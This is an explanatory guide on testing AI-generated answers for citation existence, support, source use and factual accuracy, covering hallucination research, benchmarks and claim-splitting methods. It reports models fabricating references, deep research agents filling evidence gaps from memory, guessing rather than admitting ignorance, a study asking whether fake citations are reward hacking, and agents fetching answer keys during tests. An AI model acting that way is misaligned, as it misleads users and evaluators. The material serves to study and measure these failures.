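# Checking the sources and the factual accuracy of AI-generated text

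## What has to be checked in an AI-generated answer

Many generative AI systems, such as chatbots, now cite sources in their answers. A tester has to check whether each statement is true, as with any text, and also whether the cited sources exist and support the statements they are cited for.

A *claim* is one statement in an answer that can be true or false by itself. A *citation* is the web address, reference or document name attached to a claim. The *source* is the page or document that the citation points to, and the *attribution* is the asserted link between the claim and the source.

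A tester who follows a citation to a page about the right subject still doesn't know whether the page contains the claim, whether the page is correct, or whether the model used the page to produce the claim.

### Where answers come from

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what precedes it. It learns to do this in *pretraining*, on a vast body of text, and further training shapes it to follow instructions. What it retains is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When a model answers "from memory", it generates the text from those numbers alone, without running a search, using a supplied document or looking up facts. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains that the model predicts a plausible continuation, which may or may not be true.

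This works for anything with a pattern, such as spelling, but goes wrong on arbitrary facts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares this to image recognition. An algorithm can learn to label photographs of pets "cat" or "dog", but none could learn to label each one with the pet's birthday, because birthdays are essentially random.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, express the same idea mathematically. They consider the yes/no task of deciding whether a text is valid, when half the texts are valid and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task by accepting the texts to which it gives a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that a pretrained model's rate of false output is at least about twice that classifier's error rate. For a birthday that never appears in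 the training text, the yes/no task is close to a coin toss, so a false date is close to certain unless the model abstains (answers that it does not know). It also follows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should produce falsehoods on at least 20% of birthdays. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, because the training text repeats them all.

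References are often one-off details of this kind. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama gave three different titles, with the years 2002, 2005 and 2007. All three titles were wrong, and the dissertation dates from 2001. ChatGPT did give the right university, so checking only that detail would have been falsely reassuring.

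In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), the system first searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question and adds the best ones to the model's input. The model then generates an answer from the question and the passages together. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) built a typical pipeline. They cut Wikipedia into chunks of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and put the page title in front of each chunk. For every question, a keyword search picked 30 chunks, a second program re-ranked them, and the top five went to the model.

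Answering from search results can fail in several places. The search may miss the passage that matters or return one that is false. A 100-token chunk may end just before the sentence that retracts its claim. The model also still draws on its parameters, so even with five passages in its input, it can generate a detail that none of them contains. Kalai and colleagues add that search does little to prevent miscalculations, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

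RAG does not produce citations by itself. Developers have to add a mechanism for them, according to *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers on text generation with evidence. Some developers instruct the model to write citations along with the answer. Others let the model write first and then have the system search for a page to cite for each statement. A citation added afterwards may point to a good page, but it cannot show where the statement came from.

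A *deep research agent* searches repeatedly and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit all offer one, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026). *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the process to three actions. "Search" returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short snippets; "fetch" returns the text of one page; "stop" ends the search, and the agent writes up what it has collected. The agent searches more than plain RAG does, and it also reuses its own output. In the formal description in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), the agent's plans and interim analyses feed into its later steps alongside the pages, so an early misreading can appear in the report as a finding.

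Yu and colleagues classified the errors in the step-by-step logs of such agents. Some agents relied on the snippet and never opened the page, so a citation can point to text that the model never received. When two sources conflicted, others chose the earlier or more prominent one. The third error, the most troublesome for a tester, occurred when the evidence ran out but the report's structure required a figure or a paragraph, and the agent filled the gap from memory. The judge model in that study found this third error in 25 of 100 reports from one agent framework and 80 of 100 from another.

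### Four checks

An *existence check* tests whether the cited source exists and matches the details given. A dead link does not prove that the source was invented, because pages disappear. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) therefore classifies a dead link as stale if a web archive has a snapshot of the page, and as hallucinated if it has none.

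A *support check* tests whether the cited source states or implies the claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual standard, called "attributable to identified sources". A claim meets this standard if the system supplies a source with it and a generic reader with the source open would agree that "according to this source, the claim holds". The formal definition also requires a chosen level of confidence for the reader's judgment and a stated time as of which the claim is read.

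The wording allows for modest inference. One example is the statement "he was 25 years old", from a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album. Nobody can test it in that form, so the tester first expands it to "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out". The source doesn't state his age at the time, but a reader who calculates it from his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968), both given in the source, will accept the sentence. Readers differ in how much inference they accept. In another example, the running times of three films are added to get 558 minutes for "The Lord of the Rings" trilogy, but only a reader who knows that those three films make up the trilogy can confirm the total.

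Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude truth and source quality from their test of attribution. The claim that the earth is flat passes if the cited source is a flat-earth pamphlet that says so.

A *source-use check* tests whether the model drew a claim from the source it cites. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of Germany can produce "Berlin" from its parameters and cite a retrieved page that also gives Berlin. The answer and citation look the same whether or not the model used the page, so reading the page can't settle the question. The tester has to change what the model receives and see how the output changes. In one of their tests, the model cited 57% of the planted documents that contained the words of its answer but not the claim. If a hospital gives its assistant vetted guidelines, the vetting protects patients only to the extent that the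 assistant draws its answers from them.

An *accuracy check* tests whether the claim is true, judged on the best evidence available and not only on the cited source.

If a source does not exist, the citation also fails the checks on support and source use, because nothing supports the claim and the model cannot have drawn on the source. But passing one check does not guarantee passing another. A real page may not contain the claim. A page that supports the claim may be cited with the wrong author or date, and so fail the existence check on its details. A model may take a claim from a page by misreading it, which passes on source use and fails on support. Wallat and colleagues include support in their definition of a faithful citation, so this last case fails under their definition, but a tester who wants to know what to repair is better off with separate verdicts on support and source use.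 Whether the claim is true is independent of these checks, except that a supported claim is true whenever the source is right on the point.

The published names for these checks can be misleading. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, score citations on "Link Works", "Relevant Content" and "Fact Check". They report the third score as "factual accuracy", but it measures support, because the test compares the claim only with the cited page. Scores on the three measures can differ widely. For GPT-5.4, every link worked, while 48% of citations passed the third test. "Citation faithfulness" is more confusing because it is used in two senses. For Wallat and colleagues, it requires that the source influenced the answer, while Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, use it for support, so two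 published rates of "citation faithfulness" may measure different things.

### An invented example

Suppose that someone asks an assistant about a local library. The library, the architect and the sources are all invented. The answer reads:

> "The Harrow Street library opened in 1912 [1]. It was designed by Ada Finch [1] and draws 40,000 visitors a year [2]."

Page 1 is real and gives 1912 as the opening year, but the city archive shows 1921. Page 1 does not mention the architect, though Ada Finch did design the building. Address 2 never existed, and no source gives a visitor figure.

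| Claim | Existence | Support | Source use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The library opened in 1912 | Passes | Passes | Unknown from the answer alone | Fails |
| Ada Finch designed it | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| It draws 40,000 visitors a year | Fails | Fails | Fails | Undetermined |

Page 1 supports the opening year in the answer, but the year is wrong, probably because whoever wrote the page swapped two digits. A tester who checks only whether the cited page supports the claim will approve it. Only an experiment can show whether the model took the year from page 1 or from its parameters. The architect's name is correct, but page 1, which the answer cites for it, doesn't mention the architect. A reader who follows the citation may therefore start to doubt a true claim. The name must have come from somewhere else.

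The visitor figure needs its own verdict. Nobody has shown that the library doesn't draw 40,000 people a year, so marking the claim false would go beyond the evidence. Dropping it from the count would make the system look more reliable than it is, because the system gave a precise number and made up an address to go with it.

In the answer, one claim in three is supported and one in three is true, but no claim is both. An average of the two scores would not show this.

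### The order of work

The tester first chooses the questions. Almost any model will look better than it is on a test made up of country capitals, so a fair test includes some questions, like the one about visitors, to which the right response is that no figure is available. The tester then collects the answers and splits them into claims. For example, the second sentence of the library answer joins a true claim to one that nobody can verify, so a single verdict on the sentence would be wrong about one of them.

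Of the four checks that follow, existence comes first because it takes the least effort and because a source that does not exist needs no check for support or source use. The accuracy check still has to cover every claim, including those whose citations have failed.

A *checker* gives these verdicts. It can be a person, a program or a *judge model*, which is a language model that a tester uses to grade the output of another. A program can test whether a web address responds. Checking whether a page supports a claim requires reading the page, and for thousands of citations testers usually use a judge model to do this. In the pipeline of Onweller and colleagues, a parser extracts each claim and its citation from the report, a second program downloads the cited page, and the judge model receives the claim and the page. It returns 1 if the page supports the facts in the claim and 0 if the page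 contradicts them, lacks them or leaves the matter uncertain. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of these verdicts by hand to align the judge model with human judgment.

That review belongs to the fourth step, measuring the checker. A tester who skips it may attribute results to the system that are due to the checker. Goo and colleagues ran five checkers on the same answers, and the measured share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%. The last step is the report, which should give the result of each check separately and name the checker used. Goo and colleagues argue that rates from different papers can't be validly compared unless the checker and procedure are named.

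## Choosing test questions and scoring guesses

The choice of questions limits what a test can measure. Questions with one known answer, such as a date or a name, are the easiest to grade, because a judge model only has to compare each answer with an answer key. If the tester also switches off web search, the results show what the model has stored in its parameters and whether it abstains when it has stored nothing. This kind of test can't assess citations, because a one-word answer from memory has none.

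Questions about a supplied document test whether the document supports the model's answer. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a Google benchmark, each prompt contains a document, and the model has to write a long answer that stays within it. The tester knows exactly which text the model received, which is seldom true when a system searches the web. The grader also needs the document to check whether it supports everything in the answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, runs GDP.pdf, a benchmark on 4,592 pages of professional documents. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the judge model receives the answer and one grading criterion at a time, but not the documents. It can confirm that an expected figure appears in the answer, but it can't check an extra, invented sentence against the source.

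Open research questions, such as a request to review the evidence on a drug, most resemble how people use deep research agents. They have no answer key, so the tester has to check the report claim by claim. A single score for the whole report is hard to define. Kalai and colleagues count any answer with at least one falsehood as an error, but concede that counting the errors would be more natural for something like a biography. Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs, reduces the score for a task to zero if the response contains even one material hallucination.

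Questions with no correct answer are the most direct test of invention. If nobody has written a paper on the point, any paper that the model cites for it is either made up or misused. The difficulty is proving that no such paper exists. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, searched four databases for each invented title and dropped it if anything came close in spelling, then dropped any whose meaning came too close to a real title. In a trial, the meaning filter caught all 30 near-duplicates, and it also threw out three of six papers that were merely related. For this purpose that is the safer mistake. (Red-teaming toolkits use a relative of these questions, the prompt with a false premise.)

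A test can't consist of unanswerable questions alone, because a model that always abstains would get a perfect score.

### How three benchmarks are built

OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, in late 2024, and it quickly became the industry standard for testing what models know without search. Its questions overrepresented certain topics and formats. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) filtered and modified them to make a set of 1,000, and improved the instructions for the model that judges the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score on the new set in September 2025, ahead of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, but all three models are now several releases old.

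Google's FACTS suite has separate parts for answering from memory, with search and from a supplied document, and for answering questions about images. For the memory part, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) started with questions in which many users had shown interest and kept those that models found hard. Wikipedia has to support every answer, so the fact was probably in the model's training data, and a wrong answer suggests poor recall.

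*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) covers 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities. An agent built on GPT-5 generated 6,000 questions from authoritative sources and then revised them. The question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It deleted a question about the exact date the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tests knowledge of one page rather than of the subject.

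The models answer without tools, and the prompt says that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A judge model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the answer key gives the heating value of a fuel as 24.8, then "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that admits ignorance but then names two possible answers, one of them correct, counts as not attempted.

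Even with an answer key, grading involves judgment calls. Under the 2025 version's instructions, the judge model should mark "100.2 million" as correct when the key has "100 million", but "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the key has 28. A tester who borrows a grading prompt should try it on a few dozen answers first.

FACTS and AA-Omniscience both select difficult questions, so a model's error rate on them is a poor guide to its error rate on everyday questions. Selecting for difficulty also tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because they look difficult when good models "fail" them.

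### Scoring 100 answers

Suppose that two models answer the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong | 40 | 5 |
| Abstained | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Right minus wrong | 20 | 50 |
| Guess rate | 100% (40 of 40) | 11% (5 of 45) |

The *guess rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. Artificial Analysis calls it the "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread as the share of answers that are wrong. For model B that share is 5 of 60, or 8%. The guess rate leaves out lucky guesses, because those count as right.

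A scores higher on accuracy, but B scores much higher on right answers minus wrong ones. Suppose also that both models know the same things and that A guesses where B abstains. A's 40 guesses then added 5 right answers and 35 wrong ones. If each wrong answer loses more than one-seventh of a point, B scores higher overall, so A is the better choice only for someone who is almost unharmed by wrong answers.

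*Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) already used right minus wrong, under the name "effective reliability", along with two measures of whether a model abstains on the right questions. To compute those two measures, the tester also has to find out what the model would have answered when it abstained. If B would have got 5 of its 40 abstentions right, then the other 35 were justified (88%). If B had answered every question, it would have got 40 wrong, and it abstained on 35 of those (also 88%). These two figures can show when a model has started to abstain too often, which the guess rate cannot.

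A model that abstains on every question has a guess rate of zero and a right-minus-wrong score of zero. In 2025 that score would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested, since only three scored above zero. Every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest halving the penalty for wrong answers in a future version. The simplest safeguard is to publish accuracy and the guess rate together.

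### Current guess rates

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives guess rates on AA-Omniscience as of late October 2026: 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum reasoning effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. The company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59%, measured that month, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

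The guess rate depends on the settings as well as the model. On the early December leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Carbon has a rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, comes next after the two Gemini models, at 8%, so a low guess rate evidently does not require much knowledge.

A model can also get the best overall score without a low guess rate. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the same leaderboard with an accuracy of 79% and a right-minus-wrong score of 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong, out of the 21% it did not get right, for a guess rate of roughly 57%. It leads because it answers so many questions correctly that few are left to guess on. On the rest, a user would still get a wrong answer more often than an admission of ignorance.

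Scores have risen a lot. The best right-minus-wrong score in November 2025 was 4.8, and the question set has since become harder. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guess rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October, so GPT-6.2 Astra's guess rate of 59% doesn't show that OpenAI's models have become worse.

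### Does accuracy-only scoring cause guessing?

Kalai and colleagues argue that common scoring methods reward guessing. Suppose a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, guessing scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is the better strategy whenever *p* is above zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric might still rank an abstention below a fair answer containing hallucinations. Developers tune their models to do well on such benchmarks, so by this argument a few extra hallucination tests will change little while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

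Their remedy is to state the penalty in the prompt and tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A guess with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives a penalty of 9. (For 75% the formula gives 3, though the paper has 2.) Model A's guesses, which are right one time in eight, would average zero points at a threshold of 12.5%. A tester can also run the same questions at several thresholds to see whether the model abstains more as the threshold rises.

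AA-Omniscience only partly follows this advice. Its score is right answers minus wrong ones, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 50%, but the prompt doesn't state a threshold. A model that abstains below 80% confidence therefore loses points, even though the instructions seem to call for such caution.

One objection is that the incentive to bluff may come from human raters instead. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Training on their preferences would teach a model to bluff even if every benchmark penalised it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) allows for this explanation and adds another, a proof that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. The proof seems less damaging to Kalai and colleagues, because it counts any departure from the correct output as a hallucination,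 including an abstention, and they only want models to abstain more.

Penalties also don't suit every task. Artificial Analysis (2025) defended them for factual questions but noted that in coding, an attempt that might fail can still be useful. Penalties can also teach a model to abstain too often. The training method in *REIN* (2026) therefore penalises unnecessary abstention. It samples several answers to the same question and, if any of them is verifiably right, treats "I don't know" as unjustified, even if another attempt failed.

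The more basic gap is that the argument shows only what a score-maximising model would do, not that benchmark scores made existing models guess. Kalai and colleagues themselves give a second cause of wrong answers, that the model lacks the fact, and it is impossible to tell from a wrong answer alone which cause was responsible.

### What happens when the prompt asks for citations

Naboulsi tried to separate the two causes in a pre-registered study, publicly recording the hypotheses and planned analysis before testing any model. The 900 questions cover US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third request well-known works, a third real but obscure ones, and a third works that do not exist. Twelve openly available models answered each question under four prompts. Three were base models, which had only been pretrained, and nine were "post-trained" versions of them, which had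 been trained further.

The clearest result came from changing only the prompt. The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

| Prompt | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 9.0% | 34.2% |
| Question plus a request for at least two citations | 0.8% | 73.7% |

Asking for citations lowered the fabrication rate by 8.3 points in base models and raised it by 39.5 points in post-trained ones, a difference of 47.8 points. That figure includes a correction to the checking procedure. The difference was 33.5 points under the procedure as registered, and 41.5 with three more models added. The evidence for the fall in base models is weaker, because those models seldom cite anything and a fourth base model, added later, fabricated more when asked for citations.

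A third prompt asked for a thorough answer of similar length without mentioning sources, to test whether requests for citations lead to more fabrication only because they produce longer answers. Post-trained models fabricated references in about 45% of these answers, about 28 percentage points less than when asked for citations, so length does not explain most of the effect. The number of citations explains a good part of it. Across all models, the request for citations raised the average from 0.9 to 1.5 per answer, and an answer counts as fabricated if it contains even one fabricated citation.

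The registered prediction about training failed. Naboulsi reasoned that if models fabricate because training rewarded it, post-training should raise fabrication most on obscure works, where the incentive to fabricate is greatest. The rate on obscure works did rise steeply, from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after the last stage of training, but no more steeply than on well-known ones. The study could easily have missed an effect of the predicted size with twelve models, but it also found none with fifteen, which gave it a better chance of detecting one. Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven", since a model that merely obeys the request for sources, without being able to look any up, would behave the same way.

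The models had between 8 and 72 billion parameters and did not use retrieval, so the rates do not apply to the leading commercial assistants. All the human labels used to validate the judge model came from one person, Naboulsi. A hand check found that 12 of 60 citations the judge had labeled fabricated were not, and the judge also began applying that label more readily partway through the run. The difference between prompts is much more reliable than any single percentage.

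A fabrication rate depends on both the model and the prompt. The same post-trained models could be reported at 34% or 74%, depending on the prompt. When a fourth prompt included the statement that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%. Such wording does not always work. DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday only "if you know", and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Testers should take the wording from real users where possible, run each question with and without a request for sources, and publish both prompts.

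Scoring must not reward an answer just for having citations. Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, and it preferred the post-trained model's answer to the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the preference almost disappeared. Some current benchmarks are vulnerable to this problem. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, the judge models can't open the sources, so Artificial Analysis instructs them to assess whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed", criteria that an invented reference can meet.

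### Leaked questions and outdated answer keys

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training text of the next models, which then score well by recalling the answers. Jackson and colleagues published only 600 of their 6,000 questions for this reason. For version 1.1, in October 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped those 600 and the questions that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. That version has 3,000 questions, and its scores are not comparable with those from the earlier version.

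A private set also makes leaks detectable. At the launch of version 1.1, 86 models scored almost the same on the public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points. If a later model does much better on the public questions, they were probably in its training data. However, the original public set of 600 questions was too small for reliable results by subject, though it was large enough for an overall score.

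Test answers can leak to a system with web search even if it never trained on them, because it can find the answer key during the test. Naboulsi notes that since August 2026, Artificial Analysis has given zero to coding attempts that fetched a reference solution from the web. Testers of search assistants need to check the logs for fetched answers too.

Answer keys also go out of date. FACTS accepts only questions whose answers don't change or that specify a date, such as "Who was the US president in 1995?" AA-Omniscience puts version numbers into its software questions. Facts newer than the model's training text cause the opposite problem. Naboulsi had to replace 45 court opinions from 2023 or later in the group of well-known works, since a model could miss them just because it was trained too early. Unanswerable questions can become answerable if somebody publishes a paper on the missing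 subject, so the tester has to repeat the search before each new round of testing.

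## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

Many sentences need more than one verdict, like the second one in the library answer. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 4.4 facts per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT. In 40% of the sentences, Wikipedia supported some of the facts but not others.

Measured accuracy also depends on whether claims or sentences are graded. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, graded biographies from Gemini 2.5 Flash both ways and found 72% of the claims correct but only 46% of the sentences. The first figure leaves out subjective claims, so the two don't cover quite the same text. Claims are also easier to grade consistently. When a second judge model regraded samples from four models, it agreed with the first on about 91%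 of claims and 83% of sentences.

### From the answer to a list of claims

Most methods use a language model to go through the answer sentence by sentence, first removing anything that can't be checked. If the library answer had ended with "It is well worth a visit," that sentence would be dropped because no evidence could settle it. "The charming library opened in 1912" would be kept, but without "charming".

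Next, the model splits the sentence. "It was designed by Ada Finch and draws 40,000 visitors a year" becomes two claims, both about an unnamed "it". The model then replaces "it" with the library's name. Finally, each claim needs its own citation:

| Claim | Citation |
|---|---|
| The Harrow Street library opened in 1912. | 1 |
| Ada Finch designed the Harrow Street library. | 1 |
| The Harrow Street library draws 40,000 visitors a year. | 2 |

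The model should restore a claim's missing context using only the question and the surrounding text. If an answer gives the wrong opening date for a library and the model silently corrects it to 1921 while extracting the claim, the fact-check will miss the error.

Some sentences lose meaning if they are split too finely. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a sentence saying that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Splitting it into "Johnson was impeached" and "impeachment is for serious misconduct" loses the claim about the precedent. To avoid this, the procedure in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) has the model first note any relation that the claims must preserve, such as cause, time, comparison, negation or who said what.

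There is also no natural point at which to stop splitting a claim. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses the example that California and New York banned plastic bags. This splits sensibly into one claim per state, but further splitting could produce "California exists". For citation testing, it seems reasonable to stop when further splitting would only produce parts that don't need separate sources.

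### Attaching the citations

Onweller and colleagues extract citations with fixed rules instead of a language model. Their parser uses the report's formatting to find numbered references, footnotes, bare web addresses and links embedded in text. It expands a range such as [1-3] into three references, merges duplicate addresses, and ignores blocks of computer code, where square brackets have other uses. This method always produces the same list from the same report and takes almost no computation.

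The parser works by sentence, which causes trouble when one sentence has two citations. In the library answer, it would pair the whole second sentence with page 1 and again with address 2. Even if page 1 named the architect and page 2 gave the visitor figure, both pairs would fail the support check because each page would support only half the sentence.

A language model can match [1] to the claim about the architect and [2] to the claim about the visitors. It can also handle a citation in words, such as "according to the city archive", which has no fixed format for a parser to find. But its output may vary between runs, and it can miscopy a long web address, which the existence check would report as an invented source. A sensible compromise is to have a parser collect and number the addresses and to use the model only to match the numbers to claims.

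Either way, the tester has to decide what a citation at the end of a paragraph covers. Onweller and colleagues apply it to all the preceding uncited sentences in the passage, since models often use one reference for several related claims. Suppose the library answer had three sentences and only one citation, after the visitor figure. Under this rule, the cited page also has to support the opening year and the architect, and if it doesn't, two more unsupported citations count against the system. If the tester applies the citation only to the sentence that contains it, those two claims count as uncited instead. Citation recall is the same under both rules, because the two claims lack support either way, but citation precision can differ a lot. The report should therefore state the rule next to the score.

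### What the published methods changed

FActScore established the approach of splitting a long answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and reporting the share that a chosen source supports. Min and colleagues applied it to biographies of 183 people, with Wikipedia as the source. ChatGPT scored 58%, and Perplexity, which searched the web, scored 72% (both 2023 versions). Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the paper also introduced an automatic version.

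Biographies are almost all fact, but most long answers also contain advice, examples and opinions. A method that extracts everything will penalise a model for statements that nobody could verify. VeriScore extracts only claims that describe an event or a state, together with the times, places and other details needed to identify it. Its extraction model receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns with what they refer to. VeriScore extracted about 3 claims per 100 sentences from creative stories and 231 per 100 from continuations of nonfiction books. Three raters compared its claims with those of SAFE, an earlier method that reuses FActScore's prompt, and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgments.

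Metropolitansky and Larson found that this caution has a drawback. They ran four methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o for each. The methods included Claimify, which they developed, and DnD, the splitting step of DnDScore.

| Method | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable information covered | Uncheckable information left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
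| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore's claims were almost always faithful to the answer, but they left out more than 40% of its checkable content. DnD left out the least, but about one in nine of its claims did not follow from the answer. Claimify best balanced faithfulness and coverage, though its own developers designed the comparison and ran it on one set of answers.

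Claimify differs from the others mainly in how it treats ambiguity. It has a separate step for sentences with more than one reading, such as one saying that AI has "advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which leaves unclear whether both companies did both. If the context doesn't show which reading is meant, Claimify drops the whole sentence, even if part of it is clear. This avoids checking a claim the answer never made. But a reader may still rely on the sentence and its citation, so a tester should count the dropped sentences and review them by hand. Claimify also puts restored context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so a checker can see which words the extractor added.

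Restoring context to a claim can make it unclear which part is wrong. Suppose "He was a director" becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director". If a checker marks the longer claim false, a reader can't tell whether the error is in the profession or the decade. In *DnDScore*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) give the checker both versions and have it judge the short claim, using the longer one only as context.

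Wanner and colleagues tried this and several other combinations on the same set of biographies from 12 models. The average score was 33% when the checker was given only the bare claims, 46% when the extractor restored context after splitting, and 62% when it restored context before splitting and the checker was also given the full sentence. Since the biographies didn't change, the method alone nearly doubled the score. They defend their approach with examples rather than gold labels, so it is unclear which score is most accurate. The checker was also a small model by current standards, with 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might depend less on the wording.

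Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, question whether every sentence needs splitting. In their method, a model lists the pairs of things that a sentence connects, such as "library" and "Ada Finch", and the pairs form a network. If the network is in one piece and no two things in it are more than three links apart, the checker judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise it judges each pair separately, turns any it can't settle into new claims, and searches again for evidence on those.

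ElementCheck checked about 18 sentences per answer, while VeriScore checked 34 claims. Wang and colleagues compared the two on 2,468 sentences that both had covered, using balanced accuracy, which averages a checker's accuracy over the possible verdicts. With three verdicts (supported, refuted or not enough information), ElementCheck scored 57% and VeriScore 52%. With only "supported" and "not supported", both scored about 74%. In a separate comparison, DnDScore scored 54% and ElementCheck 51% with three verdicts, and they tied with two. So splitting less can save work without much loss of accuracy, at least for an overall score.

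ElementCheck is less suited to testing citations. The second library sentence forms a small, connected network, so ElementCheck would check it as a whole and again give one verdict for both the architect and the visitor figure.

### Precision and F1@K

*Factual precision* is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. If an answer contains *N* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, precision is

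*P* = *S* / *N*

FActScore is the average of this figure over the answers in which the model did not abstain. Min and colleagues say they assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every claim matters equally. The last assumption is the hardest to accept outside biographies, because in a medical answer it gives a wrong dose the same weight as a wrong year of discovery.

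Precision also rewards saying little, since a model that states one safe fact and stops gets 100%. For this reason, tests with long answers, such as LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, often use a score called F1@K. It adds a form of recall based on *K*, the number of supported claims expected of a complete answer:

*R* = min(*S* / *K*, 1)

F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), or 0 if *S* is 0

If *K* is 64, an answer with 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims has a precision of 40/50 = 0.80 and a recall of 40/64 = 0.625, so its F1@K is 1.00/1.425, or 0.70. An answer with only 8 claims, all supported, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.125, so its F1@K is 0.22.

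The result depends heavily on *K*, so a published F1@K score is hard to interpret unless *K* is reported too. With *K* at 40, the first answer would score 0.89 instead of 0.70. Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims extracted from the responses of all the models they tested in a subject area. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the same formula but takes the median number of supported claims, which is usually lower. Under either definition, adding a few models that give long answers can raise *K* and so lower the scores of models whose answers haven't changed.

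### How splitting distorts a score

Trivial claims are the easiest way to inflate a score. Song and colleagues found that SAFE had extracted "3.2 is a number" as a claim. In the worked case above, adding 24 true claims like this would raise precision from 0.80 to 0.86, recall to 1 and F1@K from 0.70 to 0.93, even though the ten unsupported claims would remain. A model can get the same effect by padding its answer with facts that everybody knows.

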